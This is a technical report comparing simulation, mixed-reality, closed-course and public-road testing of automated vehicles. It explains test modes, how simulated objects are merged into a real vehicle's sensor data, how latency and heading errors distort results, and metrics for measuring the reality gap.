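# Simulation, mixed-reality and real-world testing of automated vehicles compared on realism, cost and controllability

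## What a driving test consists of, and which parts can be simulated

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that drives itself using sensors, computers and software. Developers and authorities can test it in a computer simulation, on a closed course (a track or proving ground without public traffic), on public roads, or in mixed reality, where a real vehicle reacts to simulated traffic. Regulators increasingly expect evidence from several of these. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a proposed UN global technical regulation requires manufacturers to validate their systems virtually, on the track and in real-world driving. UN News (2026) reported in June that the new global rules also require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria.

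Public-road testing alone would not be enough. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) cites an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show, with statistical confidence, a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. Software changes can require new evidence, and every kilometre on the road exposes other people to the failures that testers hope to find.

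### What the driving system does

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that can together carry out the whole driving task continuously in the conditions they were designed for. The task includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the surroundings, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Systems that do only part of this task, such as adaptive cruise control, count as driver assistance, but much of the testing literature covers them together with ADSs because many of the same methods apply to both.

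*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual chain of modules that responds when a pedestrian steps out in front of an automated car. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Perception software detects the pedestrian in those data, while localisation software works out where the car is, often by matching lidar data to a detailed map and combining the result with data from satellite positioning and motion sensors. Planning software then predicts where the pedestrian will go and chooses a path and speed for the car. Control software turns that plan into commands to the brakes and steering. Some systems instead use an end-to-end design, in which a single learned model maps sensor data directly to driving commands.

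The chain is also a loop, because braking changes the car's position and therefore the next camera image. Engineers call a test closed-loop if the vehicle's actions affect what its sensors detect next. A recording of a pedestrian can be used to test whether the perception software detects people, but not whether the car would have stopped, since the recorded images stay the same whatever the brakes do.

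### What a scenario test lays down

On a public road, a tester mostly has to wait for a pedestrian to step out. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this generic testing and contrast it with short tests that deliberately create a chosen difficult situation. A scenario test is one of these short tests, in which the tester sets the road, the actors (other road users, real or simulated), the triggers and the pass criterion beforehand. The subject vehicle is the one whose driving system is being tested.

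Li and colleagues divide a scenario into a static part, chiefly the map with its road layout and signs, and a dynamic part, the movement of everything on it. If *q* describes the state of the subject vehicle (position, speed and so on) and *s* describes the states of the other moving objects, a test case consists of the vehicle's starting state *q*₀ and a whole sequence *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ for the others. The driving system's response determines the vehicle's later states, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ. In the example, the tester specifies how the pedestrian walks, while the driving system controls how the car brakes.

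A physical car rarely reaches a given point at exactly the planned moment, so it makes sense to use a trigger that ties the pedestrian's first step to the car's approach. A convenient measure for the trigger is the time to collision, which the European Commission defines for crossing situations as the car's distance from the pedestrian's line of movement divided by the car's speed. If the car travels at a steady 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), a trigger set to four seconds fires when the car is about 56 metres from that line. A pedestrian target moving at 5 km/h, the speed that the EU regulation prescribes, covers about 5.6 metres in that time. If it starts that far from the middle of the car's lane, the two will meet there unless the car slows down or swerves.

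The pass criterion determines whether the car's behaviour in the test counts as a pass or a failure. Testers call the program or person that applies it an oracle. A car that stops 30 centimetres from the pedestrian passes if the criterion is the absence of a collision, but fails if it is a minimum distance of one metre. Some methods also check traffic rules. Others infer danger from risk indices without checking for an actual violation, which Li and colleagues regard as a very different kind of result.

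A poorly chosen test case can also make the verdict worthless, whether the test is simulated or real. If the pedestrian appears 10 metres in front of a car doing 50 km/h, a failure is not evidence of a defect, because braking at 8 m/s² takes about 12 metres to stop the car even with no reaction time. If the pedestrian sets off so late that the car is already past, even an inattentive system will pass. Testers also cannot safely extend a verdict from one case to similar ones. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems and found that, contrary to what testers tend to assume, most could pass a harder test and still fail an easier one. For example, a car that stops for a pedestrian 25 metres ahead may hit one who steps out at 35 metres.

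### Six components, each of them real or simulated

A test of this kind needs a street, a pedestrian, sensor data and a car, and a tester can simulate each of these separately. In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues split a test set-up into six components:

- scenario, by which they mean only the road and the environmental conditions, such as lane markings, light and rain;
- actors, here the pedestrian and the way the pedestrian moves;
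- perception, meaning the sensing and the observations that reach the driving system;
- localisation, the estimate of the car's own position and state;
- actuation, which takes in steering, brakes, throttle and the motion that results;
- control hardware, the computer on which the driving software runs (they label it "ECU/control", after the electronic control units in a car, and include the software).

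Planning is not on the list because it is part of the system the tester wants to learn about. Most of the literature uses "scenario" to mean the whole script of a test, so this report calls the narrower component "road and conditions" from here on.

The terms "simulated" and "real" describe these components and only rarely a whole test. For example, a physical control computer can process rendered images of a pedestrian, and a physical car can brake for a pedestrian who exists only in software. Lambertenghi and colleagues classified 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real tests. The set-up was entirely simulated in 48 of them and entirely real in 3. The rest used many different combinations, 37 of which appeared in only one study each. Recorded data also counts as real in this classification, so even the three entirely real set-ups may not have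 involved a car on a road. These figures cover published research, and industrial practice may differ.

Each simulated component can make what happens in a test differ from what would happen on the street. This difference is called the reality gap, and it can lead a system to pass or fail wrongly. If the simulator shows a pedestrian at dusk more sharply than a real camera would, the system may pass in simulation and fail on the road, which produces false confidence. If the simulated brakes are weaker than the real ones, the system may fail in simulation where the real car would have stopped in time, a false alarm that sends engineers looking for a defect that does not exist. Replacing a simulated component with a real one removes only the discrepancy which that component caused, so using real brakes does not correct an unrealistic camera image.

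### The test modes

A test mode is a way of running a scenario test, defined by which components are real. *Modes of Automated Driving System Scenario Testing* (2020), from a collaboration between a University of Waterloo laboratory and the motoring organisation AAA, distinguishes four modes: simulation, mixed reality, closed-course testing with surrogate actors and closed-course testing with real actors. Surrogate actors are dummies or soft targets that stand in for people or vehicles and that a car can hit. There are seven modes if we add public-road testing and count separately the two intermediate modes in which real hardware or a real vehicle works on simulated input.

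| Test mode | Road and conditions | Actors | Perception | Localisation | Actuation | Control hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop (SiL) | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated or an ordinary computer |
| Hardware in the loop (HiL) | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Usually simulated | Real |
| Vehicle in the loop (ViL) | Simulated, over a real driving surface | Simulated | Simulated | Usually real | Real | Real |
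| Mixed reality | Real, sometimes with simulated additions | Simulated, or real and simulated together | Real and simulated together | Real | Real | Real |
| Closed course, surrogate actors | Real | Physical dummies or soft targets | Real | Real | Real | Real |
| Closed course, real actors | Real | People and vehicles following instructions | Real | Real | Real | Real |
| Public road | Real | Ordinary traffic | Real | Real | Real | Real |

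In a software-in-the-loop (SiL) test of the pedestrian crossing, the driving software is real, and the street, the pedestrian and the car are simulated. Earlier in development, engineers may run only a model of the driving logic, which is called model-in-the-loop testing. Hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) testing runs the real software on the car's control computer, so it also tests the computer's processing speed and electrical interfaces, but the pedestrian is still simulated.

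In vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) testing, a real car drives on an empty track while its driving system receives images of a simulated street, so the car brakes hard for a pedestrian who exists only in the simulation. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a small-scale version in which cameras around the room tracked a model car and sent its position to the simulator, which then updated the view. In their mixed-reality version, the model car still used its own camera and depth sensor, and the software inserted only selected objects into the real data. For the pedestrian test, this means that the street surface and light are real and only the pedestrian is simulated.

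In a closed-course test with surrogate actors, a dummy on a moving platform crosses in front of the car. The driving system works entirely on real input, but the EU regulation requires the dummy to resemble a person to radar and lidar as well as to a camera. Using a real person removes the need for a realistic dummy, but a late reaction by the car would injure them. On public roads, nobody directs the pedestrian. The European Commission's approval tests therefore check on the track whether the vehicle avoids a crossing pedestrian target, and on the road whether it respects pedestrian crossings and other local rules. Manufacturers may also use simulation, but approval may not rest on it alone.

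Sources use the mode names differently. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in the 2026 survey that the in-the-loop labels do not specify which components are simulated, and their own description of ViL allows surroundings that are only partly virtual. Law Insider's *Vehicle -In-the-Loop definition* covers any fusion of a real test vehicle with a virtual environment, on a test bed or a track, which would include mixed reality. *MMRHP* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses ViL for full-scale road testing, at the most realistic end of the range, and HiL for a miniature car in a model town 4.2 metres square that is linked to a simulator. SiL can stand for either "software in the loop" or "simulation in the loop", and the 2025 paper by Lambertenghi and colleagues uses both.

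A result "from ViL" means little unless the reader knows what the vehicle's sensors were doing. In this report, ViL means that the car really moves but everything the driving system perceives of its surroundings is simulated. Mixed reality means that the system perceives real surroundings and simulated objects together. Studies that use other names appear under the mode that matches their components.

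### Five criteria for comparing them

The choice between modes turns on five properties, each of which needs its own way of measuring:

- Realism is how closely a test resembles the real situation in the respects that affect its verdict.
- Controllability is how exactly the tester can make actors and conditions do what the scenario lays down; repeatability, or how little the conditions vary between runs, goes with it.
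- Cost is what a test takes in money, equipment and working time.
- Agility is how quickly a tester can set up and run a new or changed test.
- Scalability is how far the number of tests, actors or sites can grow before time or money runs out.

More realism usually means compromising on the other four. Li and colleagues, in their analysis of test methods, rank public roads lowest for controllability, closed courses higher and simulation highest. The survey *Simulation to Reality* (2025) observes that more realistic set-ups are often more expensive, with full-scale vehicles among the most expensive. For *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2017), Knauss, Schröder and colleagues consulted 26 engineers, managers and researchers in 2015 and 2016. The participants reported that manufacturers kept proving-ground work to a minimum because of its cost, whereas simulations could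 run in parallel, day and night. Closed courses therefore have to justify their cost, and NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, wants its own track equipment to control several actors precisely, repeat tests reliably and scale.

These are general judgements, and hardly anyone in that list had checked them by running the same test in several modes. Later sections cover studies that did. There is some reason to expect exceptions, because making one component more realistic can make another less so. A real person walks more like a pedestrian than any dummy does, but no responsible tester will let that person step out two seconds before the car arrives. The test with a real person therefore gives the car more time to react. Since reaction time decides the result, a test with a dummy or a simulated pedestrian may be closer to the accident it is meant to reproduce.

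## How mixed-reality testing joins a real vehicle to simulated traffic

In a mixed-reality test, a simulated pedestrian can step out two seconds before a real car arrives, and nobody gets hurt if the car brakes too late. The test equipment keeps the car and the pedestrian synchronized by repeating a loop of measurements and calculations many times a second.

### One turn of the loop

Lambertenghi and colleagues set out the loop for their small model car, and full-size systems work in much the same way. In the pedestrian test, one turn goes like this:

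1. A positioning system measures the car's pose, meaning its position and the direction in which it points.
2. The simulator moves a virtual copy of the car, often called its digital twin, to the same pose on a digital map.
3. The simulator checks whether the car has reached the trigger and moves the pedestrian forward by a fraction of a second.
4. Virtual sensors, which sit on the copy exactly where the real ones sit on the car, generate the image or distance readings that the pedestrian would cause.
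5. Software merges these with the readings from the real sensors.
6. The driving system responds to the merged data, the car brakes or drives on, and the positioning system measures its pose again.

The real vehicle's pose has to be precise, because any error in it shifts every simulated object. Outdoors, testers usually combine motion sensors with satellite positioning that uses corrections from a ground station. *Development and Functional Validation Method of the Scenario-in-the-Loop Simulation Control Model* (2023), from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, puts the accuracy of one such unit at 1 centimetre in position and 0.03 to 0.05 degrees in heading, if technicians install it carefully. In *Mixed-Reality Testing of Multi-Vehicle Coordination in an Automated Valet Parking Environment* (2020), Kneissl, vom Dorff and colleagues instead used a laser scanner and eight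 reflective landmarks around a car park. Only one of their three test cars was real. Its clutch caused delays and its steering could not follow the planned path closely, and neither fault had appeared in the simulated version of the car.

Even a good estimate of the car's pose may not match the map. Henry Liu and Yiheng Feng built an early full-scale system in 2017 at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town, and described it in IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality*. Small errors in the satellite positioning and the map sometimes put the car's virtual copy beside the simulated road, so they added an algorithm to move it back. They also had to lock the copy in place whenever the real car stopped, because the satellite position readings kept drifting.

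The simulated actors can follow a script or react to the car. Mcity used traffic-simulation software that models each vehicle's behaviour individually, while the University of Waterloo's simulator can repeat a virtual car's exact path and speeds in every run. In both cases, the calculations have to keep up with the sensors. If a lidar delivers ten scans a second, the software has well under 100 milliseconds to update the scene, generate the virtual readings and merge them with the real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues merged their data 50 times a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each frame.

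### Where simulated objects enter the driving system

Testers can insert a simulated pedestrian at several points in the chain from the vehicle's sensors to its brakes. The later in the chain they insert it, the less of the driving system has to respond to it.

The earliest point at which simulated traffic can enter the real vehicle's system is the physical sensor. For example, a radar target simulator sends back the echo that a real pedestrian would cause. *Dynamic Vehicle-in-the-Loop* (Drechsler, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial test bench that stimulates both radar and cameras while the car's wheels turn on rollers. The test includes the sensors and all the software that uses their data, but the car stays in place, so a model has to estimate the forces that would resist its motion. The equipment is difficult to take onto a track because radar target simulators are bulky.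 In this report, a bench that simulates all the surroundings also counts as ViL rather than mixed reality.

It is easier to let the real sensor work normally and alter its output. For camera images, the usual method is alpha blending. Each pixel of the simulated picture has an opacity α between 0 (transparent) and 1 (solid), and the merged pixel is

*merged = α × simulated + (1 − α) × real.*

The blending weight α is 1 inside the simulated pedestrian's outline, where the pedestrian covers the real street, and 0 outside it, where the street stays visible. Values in between soften the edge. For example, at α = 0.5, a simulated brightness of 200 and a real brightness of 80 blend to 140. Blending alone always puts the pedestrian in front, even when a real parked van should hide them.

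Occlusion, where a nearer object hides a farther one, is easier to reproduce with depth and lidar data because they contain distances. For each direction, the software keeps the nearer surface, whether real or simulated. If the real sensor measures a wall at 12 metres and the simulated pedestrian is at 9 metres, the merged reading is 9 metres. If a real van stands at 7 metres, the reading is 7 metres and the pedestrian is hidden.

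Other systems add the simulated pedestrian directly to the object list, the driving software's record of nearby objects and their motion, without generating sensor data for it. The University of Waterloo's automated Lincoln runs both the driving software and the university's simulator, WISE Sim, on board. According to the university's *How UW Moose was used to create a self-driving platoon* (2024), the car's tracker, which links successive detections of the same object, combines detections from the simulator with those from the real detector. The university used this setup in an experiment where the car followed a virtual lead vehicle and human drivers followed the car.

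Drechsler and colleagues point out that object lists cannot be used to test perception because they usually come from idealised or statistical sensor models. The model in their own ViL system, for example, counted an object as detected if a single corner lay within 100 metres and inside a 120-degree field of view, but a real camera could easily miss a pedestrian with only one shoulder in view.

At Mcity, the real car received information about virtual vehicles by radio. Real connected cars can broadcast their location, speed, acceleration and heading ten times a second, and the simulator sent the same kind of message for each virtual vehicle. In one test a virtual train approached a level crossing, and in another a virtual car ran a red light. This method requires little computing, but it tests only the response to messages, so a driving system that relies on its own cameras and lidar would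 not react to the train.

| Entry point | What the simulator supplies | What the simulated object bypasses | What still has to deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sensor | Light or radar signals | Nothing in the driving system | Sensors and all driving software |
| Camera image | Altered pixels | Lens and image sensor | Detection, tracking, planning, control |
| Lidar or depth data | Altered distances | Laser and receiver | Detection, tracking, planning, control |
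| Object list | Positions, speeds and sizes | All sensors and detection software | Tracking, planning, control |
| Radio message | A vehicle's reported status | Cameras, radar, lidar and detection software | Radio reception, planning, control |

The choice also depends on how the driving system works. An end-to-end system may have no object list for a tester to add to. If a system compares several sensors, the simulated pedestrian has to appear in all of them at the same place and time. If the pedestrian appears in the camera image but not in the radar data, the software may treat the detection as a camera error, and the car may drive on for a reason that would not arise with a real person.

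### How delay and heading errors move an object

Suppose that the simulator draws the pedestrian from a pose that is 100 milliseconds old. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the car has since travelled

13.9 × 0.1 ≈ 1.4 metres.

A pedestrian who should appear 20 metres ahead therefore appears 21.4 metres ahead, while the real kerb and parked cars in the same image are at their correct distances. The driving system is likely to brake later than it would for a real person. With a stopping distance of about 12 metres, an error of 1.4 metres can make the vehicle fail a test it would otherwise have narrowly passed.

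The error is proportional to speed, falling to about 0.6 metres at 20 km/h and to zero when the car stands still. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², the error shrinks by 0.8 metres every second, so a pedestrian who is standing still seems to walk towards the car at 0.8 metres per second. The simulator can compensate for a constant, known delay by predicting where the car will be 100 milliseconds later, but a varying delay is harder to correct.

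A mixed-reality test should include the time a real car takes to brake, so not every delay in the loop is an error. In the system that Drechsler and colleagues built, the car began to slow an average of 225 milliseconds after the decision to brake, compared with 16 milliseconds in their pure simulation. The Wi-Fi link, which they used because the simulator ran outside the car, took only 5 milliseconds to carry a message and its reply. Most of the remaining delay came from the actuators, the sensors and the vehicle itself. However, some of the delay would not occur in a production vehicle, because the motors that pressed this car's pedals were added for the experiment.

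An error in the car's measured heading shifts the simulated pedestrian sideways by the distance to the pedestrian multiplied by the tangent of the error. At 40 metres, a one-degree error shifts the pedestrian 0.70 metres. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers that in half a second, and so would seem to enter the car's lane half a second early or late. If the error stays at one degree while the car approaches at 50 km/h, the offset shrinks to 17 centimetres at 10 metres, and a motionless pedestrian seems to drift sideways at about 0.24 metres per second. The Budapest equipment can achieve 0.05 degrees, which reduces the offset at 40 metres to 3.5 centimetres. With good instruments, delay is therefore a greater concern than heading error.

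### Simulated people and vehicles on real tracks

*Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed published account of camera-based mixed reality on a full-size vehicle. Its software inserts virtual pedestrians, cars and obstacles into the camera images of a two-seater electric vehicle. It estimates the sunlight from the weather, location and time of day to calculate each virtual object's shadow. It also compares the object's distance with the stereo camera's measurements, so that a real object in front can hide a virtual one behind it.

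The researchers tested a modular driving system and an end-to-end one that had learned to brake by imitating human drivers. With ordinary jaywalkers, the modular system collided in 12.5% of runs and the learned system in 87.5%. With jaywalkers who emerged from behind an obstruction, the modular system collided in 96% of runs and the learned system in 58%. A human driver who watched the altered video on a screen collided in only 8% of these harder runs, so most of the collisions were avoidable. The learned system tended to brake late, a weakness that had seldom appeared in earlier tests on recorded data.

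The merging took 72 to 98 milliseconds, about a fifth of the 388 to 455 milliseconds between the camera exposure and the command to the vehicle. Much of the remainder came from handling the camera's data stream. The modular system's target speed on a clear path was only 2 metres per second, so it travelled less than a metre even in 455 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a vehicle would travel 6.3 metres in that time.

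Shen and colleagues also placed real obstacles on the track and repeated the runs with virtual copies in the same positions. The modular system stopped without a collision in both cases, but its trajectories ended 1.09 metres apart on average. They consider this gap small, but it is large for a vehicle at walking pace and would matter if the pass criterion were a minimum distance of one metre. Changes in the light between runs may explain part of the gap. The comparison did not include moving pedestrians, for whom timing matters most.

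A team from the French research institute Inria tried a similar approach with lidar in February 2023 as part of PRISSMA, a national project on the safety of automated vehicles. In *Carrying Out the First Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment*, Régnier, Boudali and colleagues describe four modules: a virtual environment, a module that synchronizes the car's virtual copy with the real car, one that generates and merges sensor data, and a display for the testers. The virtual environment contains only the car's copy and the added objects. It needs no model of the buildings or the ground because the real lidar captures them, so the system is easy to move to a new site.

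At the Transpolis track, Inria's automated Renault Zoé crossed an intersection while a virtual bus or fire truck approached from the right. A virtual car followed, and the bus hid it from the lidar. In some runs the Zoé braked in time. In one it avoided the bus but hit the hidden car, and in another it stopped for the slow fire truck, then set off again and drove into it. These mistakes are plausible, and staging them with real trucks would have been dangerous, but the runs do not measure how safe the car is. The team changed the perception thresholds, controller and speeds between runs, and had no accurate record of the true scene to check the car's perception against. It also did not repeat the runs with real vehicles, so the tests cannot show how many of the collisions would have happened with them.

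Waabi, a Canadian developer of automated trucks, announced a commercial version of mixed-reality testing in July 2025. Urtasun, who founded and runs the company, explains in *The ultimate driving test for AI* (2025) that a simulator on the truck's computer changes the lidar and camera data within a few milliseconds, before they reach the driving software. She told FreightWaves (*Waabi introduces mixed reality testing system for autonomous truck safety*) that Waabi uses generative AI and learned models instead of traditional physics-based simulation to make the result realistic. Simulated actors react to each other and to the truck, and one scenario can follow another without a pause. Tech Brew's *How Waabi is combining reality and simulations to test AVs* reports that the system allows thousands of closed-course tests a day.

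A few milliseconds would be a large improvement on the 72 to 98 that Shen and colleagues measured, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels only 1.4 centimetres per millisecond. But the figure comes from the company, and Urtasun's account contains no measurements of the whole loop and no comparison with real actors. The company also gives a realism score of 99.7%, but according to Tech Brew this is for its simulator, Waabi World, and not for the mixed-reality system on the track. Neither Tech Brew nor Urtasun's article explains what the company compared to get this score, which could refer to images, lidar points or the truck's path.

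### Physical dummies that follow a simulation

All these systems need access to the vehicle's internal data, which a manufacturer may not want to share with an outside tester. Researchers in Budapest and at the Hungarian proving ground ZalaZONE have developed an alternative called scenario-in-the-loop testing. The car's digital twin drives through a simulated scenario, and when it reaches a trigger, the control software sets a physical dummy moving on the track. The driving system detects the dummy with its ordinary sensors. Testers can measure the car's movement with separate instruments, so they don't need its internal data.

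*The Scenario-in-the-Loop (SciL) automotive simulation concept and its realisation principles* (Horváth, Tettamanti and colleagues, 2019) uses "SciL" broadly, for everything between vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) testing and real traffic. In one of its examples, only the car and a traffic light are real. In this report, a test in which the car can detect only physical objects counts as a closed-course test with surrogate actors, no matter how much software directs it. Adding simulated objects makes it a mixed-reality test. ZalaZONE (2022) describes a system that injects virtual objects and controls real targets at the same time. The equipment can include a pedestrian dummy, a soft vehicle target and a steering robot, according to the Budapest University of Technology and Economics' *Test automation* (2021).

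Wireless delay matters here too, and *System Architecture for Scenario-In-The-Loop Automotive Testing* (Varga, Tettamanti and Szalay, 2021) identifies it as the limit on the test's accuracy. If the start signal arrives 100 milliseconds late, a dummy moving at 5 km/h is 14 centimetres behind schedule, but the car's sensors still measure its position correctly. With a virtual pedestrian, the same delay causes a distance error of 1.4 metres.

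Varga and colleagues demonstrated their system on an experimental 5G network. The later Budapest study (2023) used data recorded from a real car to develop its control software, but tested the software by connecting two simulators, one of which stood in for the car. This setup can test whether the trigger logic works, but not how precisely a real dummy and a real car will meet.

### What a simulated object cannot do

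Virtual objects remain imperfect even when they are in the right place. In side-by-side images of real and virtual objects, Shen and colleagues found incomplete shapes and small differences in colour, sunlight and shadow. Darkness would add to the difficulty because the car's real headlamps cannot light up a virtual pedestrian. The software has to imitate their beam and any reflection on a wet road. It also needs accurate measurements of real distances to hide one object behind another. If the camera misjudges the distance of a parked van, part of a pedestrian who should be hidden may show through it, giving the driving system a warning it would not get on a street.

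Virtual objects also have no mass. A car that hits one drives through it, and the simulator registers a collision because their outlines overlap on its map. If they overlap by only a few centimetres, an error in the pose can determine whether the simulator records a collision. Mixed reality can show the speed and angle at impact, but the damage would have to come from a model. This limitation applies to Urtasun's suggestion that mixed reality can show how well a truck limits the damage in a crash it cannot avoid. Virtual objects can pass through real ones too. In a system like Inria's, which has no model of the site, a badly planned virtual bus could drive through a real lamp post.

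The car's movements are real. In one of the Inria runs, the Zoé steered away from the virtual bus so sharply that it had difficulty returning to its path. If a person or a wall had been beside it, the danger would have been real too. Shen and colleagues closed off their test area and kept a safety driver at the wheel and a lookout outside the vehicle. Horváth and colleagues add that on a track that also has physical dummies, a car might confuse a dummy with an engineer. The track's safety equipment has to protect the engineer, because a dummy that the driving system could easily tell from a person would be a poor substitute for one.

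People on the track cannot see the virtual objects. When the Waterloo car stopped behind a virtual vehicle, the human drivers following it saw an empty road ahead and were surprised. Their reactions may therefore differ from those of drivers who can see the reason for a stop. One remedy, described by Drechsler and colleagues, is a headset that shows a pedestrian the virtual street while a tracking system reproduces the pedestrian's movements for the car. The pedestrian and car can then interact safely in the simulation, although the pedestrian is reacting to an image of a car rather than a real one.

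## Realism: what it means and how it is measured

The word "realistic" can describe four different properties of a test, and a test may have some of them without the others:

- Scenario realism: the situation could occur on a real road, and the actors behave as people and vehicles do there.
- Sensor realism: the data that reach the driving system match what real sensors would record in that situation.
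- Motion realism: the subject vehicle accelerates, brakes and steers as the real one would.
- Behavioural realism: the driving system makes the same decisions that it would make on the road.

A simulated crossing could look realistic and still contain pedestrians who move unnaturally. *Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2023) points out that vehicles in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, rigidly follow the centre of the lane, while mathematical gait functions move the pedestrians. Planning software can more easily predict the path of a pedestrian who never hesitates or turns back.

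Realism overlaps with two other terms, fidelity and validity. In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues define fidelity as how accurately a model represents selected properties of the thing it models, and use realism more broadly to mean resemblance. A brake model can have high fidelity on dry asphalt and low fidelity on ice. Validity concerns the conclusion drawn from the test. *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* connects fidelity to validity by describing how engineers measure the gap to decide whether a model's fidelity is sufficient for the intended use.

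Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, likewise said that a simulator could be good enough for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. For example, a pedestrian drawn as a grey box is enough to test whether the planner brakes for an object 20 metres ahead, but not whether the camera software recognises a person. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, accepts idealised perception in its virtual-testing procedure, but passing that procedure does not establish that a system's perception is robust.

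### Judging the scenario

Testers can measure realism by comparing the speeds, gaps and accelerations of simulated traffic with those in recordings of real traffic, or by asking people. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed et al., 2023), 50 participants viewed simulated tests on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset. The tests ran in CARLA and in BeamNG.tech, a simulator that models how car bodies deform.

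When participants explained their realism ratings, 46 comments were about the look of the cars, landscape and other objects, 27 were about physical movement, and 10 were about traffic rules and sensible driving. Participants aged 18 to 30 rated the tests 17% more realistic than older participants did. The participants could not compare the simulated drives with real drives on the same roads, so their ratings measure how plausible a test seems to a viewer, which depends heavily on appearance.

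The study also exposed a weakness in the common practice of passing a car if it stays in its lane. A car in CARLA met this criterion despite running a red light. Participants rated passing tests as safer than failing ones, but among the failing tests, they rated those with obstacles as much less safe than those without. The lane criterion does not capture this difference. Even if simulated and real-world tests agreed perfectly on such a criterion, their agreement would not show whether the car is safe.

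### Comparing sensor data

If a real and a simulated image show the same view, software can compare them pixel by pixel. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences in brightness. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts it to decibels, and for images with brightness values from 0 to 255 it is

*PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE).*

Higher values mean a closer match. The structural similarity index (SSIM) instead compares brightness, contrast and patterns such as edges. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from each image, and lower values mean a closer match.

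Without matching pairs, testers can compare two whole collections of images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) summarises the network features of each collection by their mean μ and covariance Σ, a matrix describing how the features vary together. It then calculates

*FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),*

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The kernel inception distance (KID) has the same purpose but does not assume that the features follow a bell-shaped distribution. Lower is better for both.

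Lidar produces a cloud of points in space. One way to compare a simulated cloud with a real one is to measure the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, in both directions, and average the results. This measures only shape, and a simulated cloud with the right shape can still have the wrong reflected brightness or include points that rain would have removed.

Another approach is to run the same detection software on real and simulated data and compare its mistakes. Precision is the share of reported objects that really exist, and recall is the share of existing objects that the software reports:

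*precision = true detections / (true detections + false detections)*

*recall = true detections / (true detections + missed objects).*

Suppose a pedestrian is visible in 100 images. If a detector finds the pedestrian in 90 of them and also reports 30 pedestrians who do not exist, its recall is 0.90 and its precision is 90/120, or 0.75. If its recall on the matching simulated images is 0.97, the simulated pedestrian is easier to detect than the real one. This result applies only to that detector, since another might respond to different details.

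### Comparing movement

The simplest measures of motion realism are errors in speed and stopping distance. From 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 12.1 metres. If the simulated car brakes at only 7 m/s², it stops in about 13.8 metres, an error of 1.7 metres.

For whole paths, many studies use the Fréchet distance. The usual illustration is a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, joined by a leash. Both can slow down or wait, but neither can go back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that allows both to reach the end. For paths *P* and *Q*,

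*F(P, Q) = inf over α, β of [max over t of |P(α(t)) − Q(β(t))|],*

where *t* runs from 0 to 1, α and β are all the ways of moving forward along the two paths from start to end, and "inf" picks out the smallest value that they can achieve or approach.

Suppose that a real car drives straight ahead and stops after 20 metres. Its simulated copy drives half a metre further to the left and stops after 22 metres. For the first 20 metres, a leash of 0.5 metres is enough. The real car then waits at its end point while the copy covers another 2 metres, which requires

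√(2² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.06 metres.

The Fréchet distance measures the worst mismatch, so it is 2.06 metres even though the cars were only half a metre apart for most of the drive. It also ignores timing. If one car takes a path at 20 km/h and another takes the same path at 50 km/h, the distance is zero, even though a pedestrian would notice the difference. Measuring how far apart the cars are at equal times avoids this problem.

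### Comparing verdicts

Whether a simulated test gives the right verdict is a separate question, and answering it requires running the same tests in reality. The following invented example has 100 tests:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 84 | 4 (false confidence) |
| Fails in simulation | 6 (false alarms) | 6 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 90 of the 100 tests. This doesn't show that the simulator is useful, because the real car fails only 10 tests, so a simulator that passed every test would also agree in 90. Half of the 12 simulated failures are false alarms. The four cases of false confidence, in which the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, make up 4.5% of the simulated passes but 40% of the real failures, so an error rate is hard to interpret unless its author says what it is a percentage of.

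Agreement also depends on the choice of tests. Adding 100 drives on an empty road, all of which pass in both settings, raises agreement to 95%, yet the simulator still misses four of the ten real failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want studies to publish the full table and to separate routine tests from those close to the boundary between pass and fail. Some simulators also give different results in identical runs, so a single run may put a test in the wrong cell.

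### Why good scores can accompany wrong verdicts

A difference in the sensor data affects a test's verdict only if it changes the driving system's behavior enough to turn a pass into a failure or a failure into a pass. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe this as a causal chain and argue that each link needs its own evidence.

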